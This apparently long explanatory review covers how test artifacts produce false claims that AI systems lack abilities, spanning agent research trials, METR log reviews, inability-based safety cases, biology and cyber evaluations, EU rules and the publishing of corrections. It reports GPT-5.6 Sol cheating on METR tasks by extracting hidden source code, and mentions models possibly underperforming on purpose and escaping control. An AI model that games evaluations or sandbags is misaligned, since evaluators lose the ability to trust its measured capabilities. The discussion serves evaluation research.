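Newer models did better but still did not match SDPO, and their scores don't measure invention. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of SDPO, which it had probably learned about in training. Fable 5.1 also tried to implement SDPO but stopped after several failed experiments. A test of discovery stops working once the discovery is in the training data, so Epoch will need a new human method for each generation of models. The result so far comes from one method, and Epoch plans to repeat the test with others.

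### Research questions graded by the people who had answered them

Kirgis and colleagues chose questions with no fixed measure of success. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers that human researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, had an AI agent write its own paper on each question, and asked researchers who wrote the original papers to review the results. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how to control them. The other was how to detect when a model for analyzing tables is getting data unlike its training data.

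The agent was Claude Opus 4.8 in OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold. For each question it had six days, $3,000 to spend on model use, and further credit for experiments. It reviewed the literature, repaired its rented machines and ran hundreds of experiments without help on the engineering. But the reviewers gave the papers scores of 2 ("reject") and 1 ("strong reject") on a six-point scale.

The agent failed mostly because of poor judgment. On the personas question, it had planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. On the other question, it abandoned six approaches within 14 hours, after small experiments on artificial data, and then argued that no solution of that kind could exist. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this a "'proof by example' fallacy". A researcher makes much the same mistake by taking a few failed prompts as proof that a model lacks an ability.

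Kirgis and colleagues made several checks for artifacts:

- Time: they extended the deadline by a day when the agent said it had more experiments to run. It still finished both projects with more than half of its model budget unspent.
- A software fault: a bug in OpenClaw forced the agent to restart 14 times on one project and five times on the other, and it lost some of its working memory each time. The two papers were about equally poor, which suggests that the bug was not the main cause.
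- Model and scaffold: they repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own scaffold. Most of the same failures recurred, although this agent found a more realistic dataset and spent its whole budget in about two days.
- Reasoning effort: earlier trial runs without extended reasoning had produced worse papers, so the main runs used a high setting.

These checks make a simple technical fault unlikely, but they leave other explanations open. The instructions required a paper and gave the agent no way to decline, which may have encouraged it to write up a negative result. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions in their own research, which had taken months. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the team's leaders publicly doubt that AI will soon improve itself in a runaway process, and they released the reviews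 so that others could judge.

The study covers two questions and five runs, two of them early trial runs. If two rejections were the only evidence, the agent's true acceptance rate could be as high as 78%. The detailed reviews and logs add a great deal of evidence because they show the same errors of judgment in different runs, but they cannot show how often an agent would fail on other questions. The paper calls its findings "early evidence," but the team's post about it has a less cautious title, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*.

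Part of the supporting evidence is already out of date. Kirgis and colleagues cited an experiment by Epoch in which leading models did not get better at a complex board game after 30 tries. Ou reports in *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* that Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 improve substantially over ten games.

Newer models still fall short on other open-ended work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an earlier test in which AI failed every task that an Epoch researcher took from his own job. In October 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met an average of 65% of the grading criteria on a larger set of tasks that included graphic design and research planning. The two sets of tasks differed, so the results do not cleanly measure progress, and meeting 65% of the criteria does not mean finishing 65% of the work.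 *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models, including the two named in its title, met the standard that Epoch expects of an employee.

### Reading the record of failed runs

An agent's log records the commands it ran, the output it received and often its written reasoning. Someone who reads the log of a failed run can see whether the agent made a mistake, or whether a tool was broken, a file was missing or the instructions were unclear. OpenAI's audits of coding benchmarks looked for faults in the tasks and their tests, but reading logs can also reveal faults in the scaffold.

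METR has used such a review to check its estimates of models' time horizons. A model has a time horizon of one hour if it succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour. METR estimates the time horizon by giving the model 170 software tasks of different lengths and fitting a curve to its successes and failures. A broken task that nobody can pass counts as a failure and lowers the estimate.

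METR read many of the failed runs of GPT-5, and later those of an early version of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. In the later review, some failures seemed genuine, but others came from tasks that were ambiguous or assumed tools the agent did not have. When METR removed seven problematic tasks, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's time horizon rose by about 28%, from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 28 minutes. GPT-5's rose by about the same proportion, which would take it from 2 hours 17 minutes to nearly 3 hours.

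Seven tasks are only 4% of the set, so a few broken tasks can shift the estimate substantially. The correction was still small compared with the uncertainty, since the original interval for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max ran from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. The correction also left the gap between the two models about the same. METR called its procedure "highly biased" because it had read only failed runs.

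Broken tasks matter more for stronger systems, as they do on exams. METR took the best result by any agent on each task to form a hypothetical composite agent, which had a time horizon of about 10 hours. Removing the problematic tasks raised the time horizon to 15 hours 35 minutes.

METR also checked whether its set-up was limiting GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. A larger token budget made little difference beyond 5 million tokens per attempt. Switching to OpenAI's Codex scaffold seemed to make the model worse, with a time horizon of less than an hour, although METR could not run the comparison on exactly the same tasks. On CORE-Bench, Codex had the opposite effect. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) reports that GPT-5.4 failed 19 tasks with the benchmark's original scaffold and passed 18 of them with at least one Codex setting. In one case, the original scaffold had ended the run before the main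 analysis began, according to the log.

Even well-built benchmarks need their logs read. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) argues that agents solve complex tasks in ways their evaluators do not expect, so no designer can prevent every problem in advance. Logs of successful runs matter for the same reason. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) describes how a search through logs revealed that an agent for a customer service benchmark had actual test items in its instructions.

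Evaluators who read the logs must still decide how to score what they find. In its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) found that the model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The model's time horizon is about 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure (METR's usual rule), 71 hours if the cheating runs are discarded, and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. Cheating on a task doesn't show whether the model could have done it honestly. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement of what GPT-5.6 Sol can do.

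## Claims of inability in safety arguments

Uncertainty like METR's about GPT-5.6 Sol matters most when a developer has to decide whether a model is safe to release. An inability argument claims that a system is safe because it cannot do the harmful thing, even if someone removes all its safeguards. In its simplest form it goes:

1. Causing the harm requires a certain ability.
2. If the system had the ability, the test would reveal it.
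3. The system failed the test.
4. Therefore, the system is safe to release.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sets out an early and detailed version of a safety argument based on inability. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is unlikely to cause serious harm in a particular setting. To make the argument, a red team, thinking like attackers, lists ways of using the system to cause a catastrophe. Testing these directly would be dangerous, so the team designs proxy tasks, which are safe tasks that a system should be able to do if it could carry out the harmful plans. The developer then fine-tunes the system, training it further on examples of people doing the tasks, and checks that it still fails.

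Clymer and colleagues add two premises that the simple form leaves out. The system must remain unable to do the tasks for as long as it is in use, even if people modify it or build new tools around it. The red team must also be roughly as good as real attackers at finding harmful strategies. Like Gwern, they note that it is easier to show that a system has an ability than that it lacks one.

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) works through an example about cyberattacks, in which a developer claims that a system cannot raise someone without technical skills to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice. The evidence is the system's score on practice exercises, compared with the score of real apprentices. The paper also lists "defeaters", reasons why a claim might be false despite the evidence. For example, evaluators at a company that wants to release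 a model may be tempted to choose tasks that the model does badly.

### How developers argue now

There are now fewer abilities that developers claim their models lack. Anthropic published its *System Card* (2026) in September with Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards. Anthropic assessed the model against two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower threshold is whether the model could significantly help people with basic technical training produce known weapons. Anthropic treats the model as having this ability and relies on safeguards. The higher threshold is whether the model could replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons. Anthropic still argues that the model can't do this, citing its weak original ideas, poor strategic judgment, and mistakes that take expertise to catch.

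That conclusion depends heavily on expert opinion. Biology experts rated the model's help at a median of 2 out of 4, and no expert has yet rated any of Anthropic's models as equal to a world-leading specialist. An outside analysis, *Review of the CB risk determination*, agrees that the model is unlikely to cross the higher threshold, but notes that only three experts gave ratings on chemistry and that Anthropic disclosed no independent assessment of these risks.

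The margin has been shrinking. When Anthropic released Mythos 5 in June 2026, it called the same conclusion "a much less clear judgment than for previous models." In July, Anthropic based part of its argument for Claude Opus 5 on a comparison, judging that the model posed no greater chemical or biological risk than Mythos 5. Such a comparison is reliable only if the earlier assessment was sound.

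Anthropic also relies on claims of inability in its safety arguments about AI research. According to the September system card, AI had not caused a sustained doubling in the pace of the company's progress, and the model was not close to replacing its researchers. METR's later estimates for October imply that AI had raised the pace to about 1.8 times its previous level, just under the doubling threshold, though the range of uncertainty is wide. The two measures may not match exactly, but a finding that the pace is below the threshold is weak when the uncertainty is this large.

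Developers sometimes add safeguards without proof that a model has a dangerous ability. In 2025, according to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025), the company could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 gave enough help with weapons to require stronger protections, so it released the model with them. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it "cannot rule out critical cyber capabilities" in an upcoming model, Astra. Under this rule, an inconclusive test is a reason not to release a model without safeguards, whereas in a simple inability argument it could be mistaken for evidence of safety.

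### How artifacts weaken the argument

Any artifact that turns successes into failures makes a test less likely to reveal an ability. Refusals are a particular problem in safety testing, because developers train models to refuse the requests that evaluators need to make. A refusal is scored as a failure, but an attacker may find a way around it. Anthropic found that several of its biology tests were prone to refusals, so it took some scores from an earlier version of the model without the usual safeguards. That version still refused occasionally, but Anthropic believes this did not significantly affect its conclusions.

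Limits on computing can have the same effect. In one of Anthropic's biological design tests, people had two to three hours, while the model was limited to two hours of tool use and one million tokens. The *Review of the CB risk determination* estimates that the people had two to ten times as many resources as the model. It recommends giving the model more computing time or showing how its score changes with its computing budget, much as Yang and Hou did when they raised the output limit on mathematics problems.

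Anthropic uses an automatic grader in a test of whether models can get around the screening of DNA orders. It warns that the grader may reject some valid approaches and accept some designs that would not work, and it plans to stop using the test.

Faulty items can also make a danger threshold impossible to reach. Suppose a developer decides to add safeguards if a model scores 85%, but correct answers to a fifth of the items are marked wrong. A model that answered every item correctly would score 80%, below the threshold.

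A model might also underperform on purpose, and evaluators cannot rule that out just by repairing the test.

### What a failed test leaves open

Suppose evaluators think there is a 30% chance that a model has a dangerous ability. Their test detects the ability 60% of the time when it is present and never gives a false positive. Among 1,000 such models, 300 would have the ability, and the test would miss it in 120 of them. The 700 models without the ability would also test negative. So of the 820 models that test negative, 120, or about 15%, would have the ability.

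If the test detected the ability 95% of the time, it would miss only 15 of the 300, which is about 2% of the 715 failures. In general, if *p* is the chance before the test that the ability is present and *d* is the detection rate, the chance after a failure is *p*(1 − *d*) / [*p*(1 − *d*) + 1 − *p*].

| Chance before the test | Chance left after failing, 60% detection | Chance left after failing, 95% detection |
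|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4% | 0.6% |
| 30% | 15% | 2% |
| 60% | 38% | 7% |
| 90% | 78% | 31% |

When a stronger model fails the same test, the result is less reassuring, because a stronger model is more likely to have the ability. A developer that keeps using an old test on new, stronger models therefore gets weaker evidence of safety each time, even if the test still detects the ability equally well.

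Running more tests helps only if they would miss an ability for different reasons. Suppose there is a 30% chance that an AI has an ability, and each test detects the ability 60% of the time when it is present. If the AI fails two independent tests, the chance that it has the ability drops to about 6%. If a missing tool caused the first failure and is still missing in the second test, the chance stays at 15%, where it was after the first test. If there is a one-in-ten chance that a hidden fault makes the test impossible to pass, the chance that the AI has the ability cannot fall below about 4%, however often evaluators repeat the test.

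Evaluators don't know either number precisely, but they can roughly estimate the detection rate by giving the test to people or models known to have the ability. Goemans and colleagues acknowledge that their template treats each claim as either true or false, and suggest that future versions assign probabilities.

### Cybersecurity tests with better tools

In April 2024, Meta released *CyberSecEval 2*, a set of cybersecurity tests for language models. Some of the tests measured whether models could find and exploit a common class of software flaw. According to SC Media's *Google framework helps LLMs perform basic vulnerability research*, no model came close to passing.

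Two months later, Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's security research team Project Zero, described Project Naptime, which gave models better tools so that they could work more like a human security researcher. Scores on Meta's tests rose. Better models are unlikely to explain much of the rise, because so little time had passed. Meta had measured how the models performed with its own set-up, so a developer who treated its scores as the models' limit would have underestimated the models. The higher scores came from exercises, and did not show that the models could find serious flaws in well-protected software.

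OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, is the company's first model to reach its "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools and access, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Naptime had already shown that the weak scores of 2024 partly reflected how the models were tested, and those scores are now also outdated. OpenAI cannot argue that this model is safe to release because it is unable to carry out cyberattacks, so its argument has to rely on safeguards.

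### A laboratory trial with novices

Biology tests for AI models usually consist of questions, but someone trying to make a weapon would also need practical skills. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomized trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. Of these, 77 could use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous topics. The other 76 had only the internet. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, everyone worked alone on five laboratory tasks that together model the process of making a virus. The staff who assessed the results did not know who had used AI.

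The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four people did so with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%), which is not a significant difference. But there were too few successes to rule out a large effect. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the success rate with AI to the rate without it runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI could have cut the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubled it.

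The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they estimate that the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. If someone had thought there was a 30% chance that AI doubles the odds and a 70% chance that it has no effect, a non-significant result should lower the 30% only to about 22%, assuming the usual 5% false-positive rate. If the 30% had been for a tripling instead, it should fall to about 11%.

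The secondary results suggest a modest benefit from AI. The AI group had higher success rates on four of the five tasks. The difference was largest for growing cells, at which 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without it (*p* = 0.059). Among people who attended nearly all the sessions, the difference was statistically significant, at 79.7% against 62.5%. With several tasks and two ways of choosing whom to count, one significant result could easily be due to chance. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 tracked steps. An analysis designed after the main results estimated that AI raised the success rate on a typical task by a factor of 1.4 (interval 0.74 to 2.62).

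The trial measured what these novices got from the models, which may be less than the models could provide. Participants had four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although cell health is judged partly by appearance. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. However, people who used AI more were not significantly more successful at growing cells, so heavier use alone may not have helped.

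People who think the danger of AI helping to make biological weapons is exaggerated can cite the trial's main result, that models that beat experts on written biology tests did not help significantly more novices to finish, while people who are worried can cite the secondary results, the small number of successes and the age of the models. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be an appropriate estimate of "worst-case frontier risk", which is what a safety argument needs. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, so even a high success rate would not have shown that a novice could make a virus from scratch.

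The models in the trial included Claude Opus 4, for which Anthropic had added safeguards as a precaution. The trial could easily have missed a doubling of the odds, so its main result does not show that the safeguards were unnecessary.

### What current rules require

The European Union has some of the most detailed rules on elicitation. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is a voluntary code that companies can sign to help show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter applies only to the small number of providers with the most advanced models. Companies that sign must:

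- use state-of-the-art elicitation, at least as good as the people likely to misuse the model could manage, and match the tools that ordinary users are likely to have
- give evaluators enough computing time for long runs and reruns, and access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards
- provide engineers to look for software bugs and refusals that could make scores artificially low
- allow enough time, with at least 20 business days given as appropriate for most cases
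- bring in qualified outside evaluators, unless none can be found or the model is no riskier than one already assessed.

These rules cover most of the artifacts that produce false failures, and they require tests to be valid and reproducible. But the Code's appendix on evaluations does not call for companies to estimate how often a test would detect the ability if the model had it. A regulator could therefore receive a well-documented failure without knowing how strongly it indicates inability.

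Artifacts could also affect the exemption for models no riskier than an earlier one. To qualify, a model must score no higher than the earlier model on relevant benchmarks, apart from negligible differences. On CORE-Bench, Claude Opus 4.5 scored lower than the older Claude Opus 4.1 until Carlini changed the scaffold. That benchmark does not measure a dangerous ability, but a similar error on one that does could make a stronger model look no more capable than a weaker one. The Code partly guards against this by requiring a safety margin for measurement error and a check for other differences between the models.

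Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce these rules by evaluating models, restricting access to them, and fining companies up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) reports that the EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later. Signing the Code does not by itself prove that a company complies with the law.

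Elicitation practice is still developing. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compared eight developers' methods with the Code. It lists measures such as flexible token limits and counting a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. The UK government's AI Security Institute has published *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* to help evaluators avoid underestimating what models can do.

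### The cost of each kind of mistake

If a developer wrongly concludes that a model cannot do something harmful, it may release the model without necessary safeguards. How bad this is depends partly on whether the developer can undo the release. A company that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it or add safeguards. Once the company has published the model's parameters, anyone can keep a copy. Goemans and colleagues argue that a safety case for a model released this way needs more foresight.

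If a developer wrongly concludes that a model can do something harmful, the mistake mostly hurts legitimate users. Anthropic acknowledges that the cybersecurity filters on Fable 5.1 will continue to block some harmless requests "out of an abundance of caution." The people blocked may include some who are trying to protect their own systems. Needless safeguards can also slow medical research, and repeated false alarms may make people less willing to believe a true one.

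Whether safeguards are worthwhile depends on their cost, the cost of the harm they would prevent, and the chance that the AI has the ability. Suppose that an AI with the ability would cause harm costing 20 times as much as the safeguards, and that the safeguards would prevent all of it. They are then worthwhile if the chance of the ability is above 1 in 20, or 5%. A developer left with a 15% chance after a weak test should add them, while one left with a 2% chance after a strong test need not. If the harm would cost 1,000 times as much as the safeguards, the cutoff falls to 0.1%, and both developers should add them.

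The calculation explains why the same evidence can be enough for one decision and not for another, although real safeguards are imperfect and nobody can precisely quantify the harm of a catastrophe. Clymer and colleagues similarly recommend that regulators set lower acceptable probabilities for more severe outcomes. The Code requires scrutiny proportionate to the risk, but also refers to the precautionary principle for risks that scientists cannot yet fully assess.

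### Whether inability can ever be proved

No developer could finish an inability argument if evaluators always had to try one more prompt, tool or training method. This objection has some force, because Naptime and CORE-Bench both showed that a new set-up can raise scores soon after a benchmark's own set-up produced low ones. A rule that no evidence could satisfy would also give developers little reason to test carefully.

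Goemans and colleagues propose that evaluators keep improving the prompts, tools and fine-tuning until they see no more false failures and further work brings diminishing returns. Ideally, evaluators should stop only when no known method would predictably produce a large improvement. The effort should also match the threat, so an argument about amateurs needs less of this work than one about a government's hackers, who may have private data and large budgets.

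A developer can claim that certain people, with certain resources, could not get a model to do something harmful during a certain period. This claim is narrower and easier to test than the claim that the model could never do it, and the developer can review it when better tools appear.

Diminishing returns from elicitation can be misleading, since progress may stall until someone finds a better method. The main protection is a margin of safety. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing easier versions of the dangerous task. If the model fails those too, a moderate improvement in elicitation is unlikely to make it dangerous. They give GPT-2, from 2019, as an example of a model with a very wide margin.

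When a model already succeeds on the easier versions of a task, no safety margin remains, and more elicitation may not settle whether it can do the harder ones. The developer should then stop relying on inability and argue that safeguards will prevent the harm. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that inability arguments would support early safety cases but that other arguments would eventually replace them as models became more capable. OpenAI followed this course with Astra, first announcing that it could not rule out the critical level and later concluding that the model had reached it.

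### Weak reasoning as a reason not to worry

Some people in public debate argue more broadly that language models cannot really reason, as studies like Apple's suggest, and that concern about advanced AI is therefore misplaced. They do not name a harmful ability.

The argument has some merit for dangers that require long and flexible planning, such as a system escaping human control. Clymer and colleagues suggest testing planning ability as evidence that a system would not devise harmful strategies that the red team missed. A model that gets stuck in loops on a small puzzle is less likely to carry out such a plan.

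But the puzzles were not designed as proxy tasks for any harm. Nobody has shown that a model must correctly list 255 Tower of Hanoi moves before it can help with a cyberattack, and models that fail to list the moves can often write a program that does. A working answer is just as useful to an attacker whether it came from genuine reasoning or from imitating training data. Unreliability offers limited protection when people can retry, and it can cause accidents when people trust the system too much.

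The argument also uses results from current or past models to dismiss concern about future ones. The early models' failures at planning, for example, did not carry over to GPT-5. A negative result is reassuring about advanced AI only if it reveals a limit that also applies to later systems, and Apple's experiments did not establish one. The researcher Samuel Bowman has warned that understating what AI can do leaves people less prepared for more powerful systems.

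Refuting a claim of inability does not show that a system is dangerous. If a model solves a puzzle after researchers raise its output limit, they still need a separate test of whether it could help someone cause harm.

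## How corrections are published, and proposed rules for replication and rebuttal

Researchers often keep citing a reported failure long after newer models have overcome it. In *The Dangers of Underclaiming*, Bowman (2022) groups this with other habits that make the best AI systems look significantly less capable than they are.

### Old failures cited as current limits

In 2017, Jia and Liang added distracting text to the passages in SQuAD, a reading test. The best system they studied fell from 81 points out of 100 to 39. Two years later, the model XLNet fell only from 89 to 69 on the same altered passages. Yet a prominent 2020 paper cited the 2017 result as evidence about "current deep learning systems," and Bowman found similar statements in other widely cited work.

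Analysis also lags behind the models. Bowman randomly sampled ten papers on pretrained language models from the analysis track of a 2021 conference. None covered a model released after the summer of 2019, and five studied only BERT, which Google had released in 2018. The median lag was nearly three years. On one commonsense test, BERT scored slightly below chance while a newer model, DeBERTa, scored 96%, so a reader who knew only the BERT papers would have badly misjudged the field.

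Bowman's other two examples are about what a result means. In 2020, Bender and Koller argued that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning, in the sense of how language connects to the world outside it. Their argument does not cover how well such a system translates or answers questions, but later papers cited it as if it did. Other papers relied on tests whose writers had kept only questions that a chosen model got wrong, so that model scores zero however able it is.

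Bowman gives three reasons to worry about false claims that AI systems fail. When these claims go unchallenged, the field wastes effort on problems that do not exist and loses credibility. Companies that see a system working will stop listening to researchers who call it useless, even when the same researchers correctly warn that it is biased. People who underrate current systems will prepare badly for stronger ones.

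Bowman presented much of this as an overreaction to hype. A reader of a draft replied that academics understate existing results in many fields, including those without hype, because people proposing a fix want the problem to look serious and people writing broad surveys may copy old descriptions without checking them. Another reader pointed to Delphi, a model trained to make moral judgments. Its developers compared its 91% accuracy with 52% for GPT-3, but GPT-3 reached about 84% with a better prompt and a few examples.

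Bowman accepted much of this reply, which explains his examples better than resistance to hype does. Researchers who say existing systems cannot do something and then present a new system that can are not resisting hype. If the usual causes are self-interest and carelessness, asking researchers to worry less about hype will not help much, but having reviewers check the date of every cited failure might. The models in Bowman's examples are now far out of date, but Gringras and Salahshoor's 2026 audit found that about half of abstracts still draw conclusions about "AI" in general.

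### Mistakes in published AI papers

In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) used GPT-5 to look for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas and calculations, in 2,500 randomly chosen papers. The papers came from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICLR, and the journal TMLR. One GPT-5 reviewer searched each paper, and a second rechecked the reported mistakes and removed false alarms.

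The checker flagged at least one mistake in 99.2% of the papers, and an average of 4.7 per paper. The average for NeurIPS papers rose from 3.8 in 2021 to 5.9 in 2025. Longer appendices cannot be the only cause, because the number also rose when the checker read only the first ten pages. Most mistakes were minor, but 24% of ICLR papers, 31% of NeurIPS papers and 36% of TMLR papers had at least one that might affect how readers understood or used the results. One paper described a dataset of about 0.3 million pairs as having 30 million.

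Human reviewers examined 316 of the flagged mistakes and confirmed 263, or 83.2%. Bianchi and colleagues also planted 90 mistakes in copies of five of their own papers, and the checker found 60% of them. If both rates held for the whole sample, about 3.9 of the 4.7 flags per paper would be real, and the average paper would contain about 6.5 mistakes. Both rates are rough, because the reviewers were members of the team and planted mistakes may be easier or harder to find than natural ones.

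These figures provide little information about artifacts, because the team told the checker to ignore choices of experimental design. James Zou, a member of the team, also worked on the 2023 study that tested GPT-4 on 500 numbers, all of them prime. A paper can describe that test with every formula correct, so a checker with these instructions could miss the flaw in its design.

### Four ways to publish a correction

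Only the original researchers can revise a preprint, which is a paper posted online before peer review. Most AI preprints are on a site called arXiv, where a revision appears at the same address, so readers who follow an old link find the corrected text. The older versions stay available. Apple's team revised its puzzle study this way five months after it appeared.

A critic can publish a comment and the original researchers can reply, as in the exchange over grammar judgments in the journal PNAS. arXiv allows this too. Its *Policies for specific content types* requires a comment to give the original paper's identifier and limits each author to one comment per paper. Further rounds must be posted as new versions of the first comment and reply. This keeps a dispute in one place, but a reader who saw the first version may never learn that a second one withdrew its main argument, as happened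 with Lawsen's rebuttal of the Apple study.

The owners of a benchmark can give the corrected test a new version number, as Epoch AI did with FrontierMath. If everyone who reports a score includes the version number, readers will know not to compare old scores with new ones. A new version number does not correct conclusions that people drew from the old version, such as Epoch's 2025 estimate of how many problems were out of reach.

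The quickest way to publish a correction is in a blog post or on social media. Narayanan and Kapoor used their newsletter to show what was wrong with the test of prime numbers. But nobody has to review a post before it appears, and nothing connects it to the original paper. *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) describes a researcher who found that a new training method had outperformed only a badly tuned alternative. The researcher reported this on Twitter but never wrote it up, because they believed the field would not value a paper about it.

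### The proposed refutations track

Unlike journals, the largest machine-learning conferences generally cannot attach a correction to a paper or force its authors to withdraw it, according to Schaeffer and colleagues. Critics can submit a critique to the main program, but reviewers may not be interested in the older paper or may have ties to its authors. Critiques in less prominent outlets get less attention. One in the online journal Distill has received 2% as many citations as the paper it criticized.

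Schaeffer and colleagues propose a separate conference track for critiques, with its own reviewing standards. A critique would have to be correct, constructive, and about something central to an influential paper. The criticized researchers could respond, and the conference would link the critique to the original paper.

NeurIPS published the proposal by Schaeffer and colleagues in its 2025 track for position papers, but as of early December 2026, no major conference appears to have created the track they proposed. The closest is a reproducibility track. NeurIPS's announcement, *MLRC 2026*, describes it as the first dedicated home for reproducibility work inside a major machine-learning conference and says that failures to reproduce a result are as valuable as confirmations.

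The new track is narrower than the proposal. NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* requires that a study first be accepted at TMLR and that it focus on reproducing or extending claims published in top machine-learning conferences or journals since 2025. Studies in the track do not become part of the conference's proceedings. Apple's puzzle study would be an eligible subject, but a company's system card or a claim in a blog post would not.

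The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge (2026), which runs the track, accepted 16 papers for a session on December 10. One award-winning paper, by three of the people who proposed the refutations track, disputes claims for min-p sampling, a way of choosing a language model's next word. So the new track accepts some critiques of the kind they had in mind.

### arXiv's limit of two papers a month

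On October 1, 2026, arXiv began limiting each submitter to two new papers per calendar month. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, calls the limit a stopgap while arXiv improves how it screens papers. Submissions had reached 40,363 in September, about double the number two years earlier, partly because of AI. The chair of arXiv's editorial advisory council said that a small share of authors was submitting many low-quality papers, which could delay other people's work for days or weeks (quoted in Gault, 2026). The total still rose in October, to about 42,000 new papers, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

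The limit hardly affects revisions. Authors can replace an existing paper freely until its fifth version, and once a week after that. These rules would have allowed Lawsen's second version, posted six days after the first, and Apple's.

The limit is more likely to affect new rebuttals, especially those by one person. It applies to whoever submits the paper, so telescoper (2026), an academic blogger, expects large groups to get around it by taking turns, which a critic working alone cannot do. Avasthi (2026), in an essay against the policy, points out that rejected papers count toward the total. So a lone critic who has posted one paper and had a comment rejected must wait until the next month to try again.

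A few weeks is short compared with the five months Apple took to revise its paper, but it could mean missing the period when a claim is in the news. On the other hand, AI has made weak rebuttals easy to write as well. Claude wrote most of Lawsen's, and other people had to spend time correcting its faulty arithmetic. If the limit keeps some papers like that away, moderators may get to the sound ones sooner.

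Two other arXiv rules may matter more to critics. Since January 2026, new authors have needed an endorsement from an established author, which makes it harder for an outsider who spots a mistake to post a correction. The computer science section also stopped taking position papers that have not passed peer review. That rule should not affect a critic who reruns an experiment, but moderators might treat a purely argumentative critique as a position paper.

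### Rules for the original claim

Bowman proposed, as a rule of thumb, that anyone who reports a failure should state what kind of model failed, whether it is much weaker than the best available, and whether the test was built to trick it. That would help readers, but it would not have exposed most of the artifacts in later disputes. Those disputes suggest six rules for the original claim.

Researchers should first prove that every item has a solution that fits within the output limit. A short solver program would have shown which of Apple's River Crossing puzzles were impossible, and a line of arithmetic gives the length of a Tower of Hanoi answer. For questions that only experts can answer, the nearest equivalent is to have a second expert solve the problem without seeing the stored answer. In open-ended research, nobody may know whether a good answer exists. Epoch AI reduced this problem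 by asking models to match a training method that people had already found.

They should also publish the model's full outputs. Karmakar and Chatterjee could correct their scoring failure without running the models again because they had saved the responses, whereas Yang and Hou had not kept some of theirs in full. Storage should not prevent this, since a thousand answers of 64,000 tokens take up roughly a quarter of a gigabyte at about four characters per token. Outputs that describe how to make a weapon, or that would leak a private exam, should go to an independent auditor instead.

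A claim of failure needs a margin of error, such as the 11% ceiling on the success rate after 25 straight failures. Comparing two success rates takes far more data than many researchers expect. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 80% to 75% at the usual 5% significance threshold, a study needs about 1,100 questions in each of two independent sets. *GSM-Symbolic* compared its new versions with only 100 original questions. Matching the questions in pairs can reduce the number needed. A study that finds no significant drop should still report how large a drop it could have missed.

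Researchers should test in several formats, chosen in advance, and report all of them. The Greek reasoning experiment at first used a single format, which hid the artifact, and reporting only the most convenient of several formats could hide one too.

The abstract and the press release should name the model and the date of the test. The 2026 press release for the Stroop study was titled *AI fails classic attention test*. With the models named there, readers would have known at once that the result was old.

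Finally, the conclusion should go no further than the evidence. Apple's data supported a claim about certain models and puzzles, but not about a "fundamental" limit. Researchers can still propose a general explanation if they label it as a hypothesis. Some evidence does justify a broader claim. The reversal curse, for instance, appeared in several model families, though the claim still had to be limited to standard training.

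### Rules for the rebuttal

A rebuttal should meet the same standard as the claim it disputes. Lawsen reported "very high" accuracy for models that wrote programs, but gave no figures. Published refutations can also contain experimental errors. Schaeffer and colleagues cite a critique of *Ensemble Everything Everywhere*, a method meant to protect image classifiers from deliberately misleading inputs. The critics first reported that the method failed, then found errors in their experiments and had to revise their claims.

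Critics who suspect an artifact should remove it and rerun the test, changing one thing at a time. Carlini changed only the scaffold on CORE-Bench, so the cause of the higher score was clear. The Spanish team that repeated Apple's puzzles changed both the model and the format, which made its results harder to compare with Apple's. When a developer has withdrawn the original model, a rerun may be impossible and critics can only rescore the saved outputs, which is another reason to publish them.

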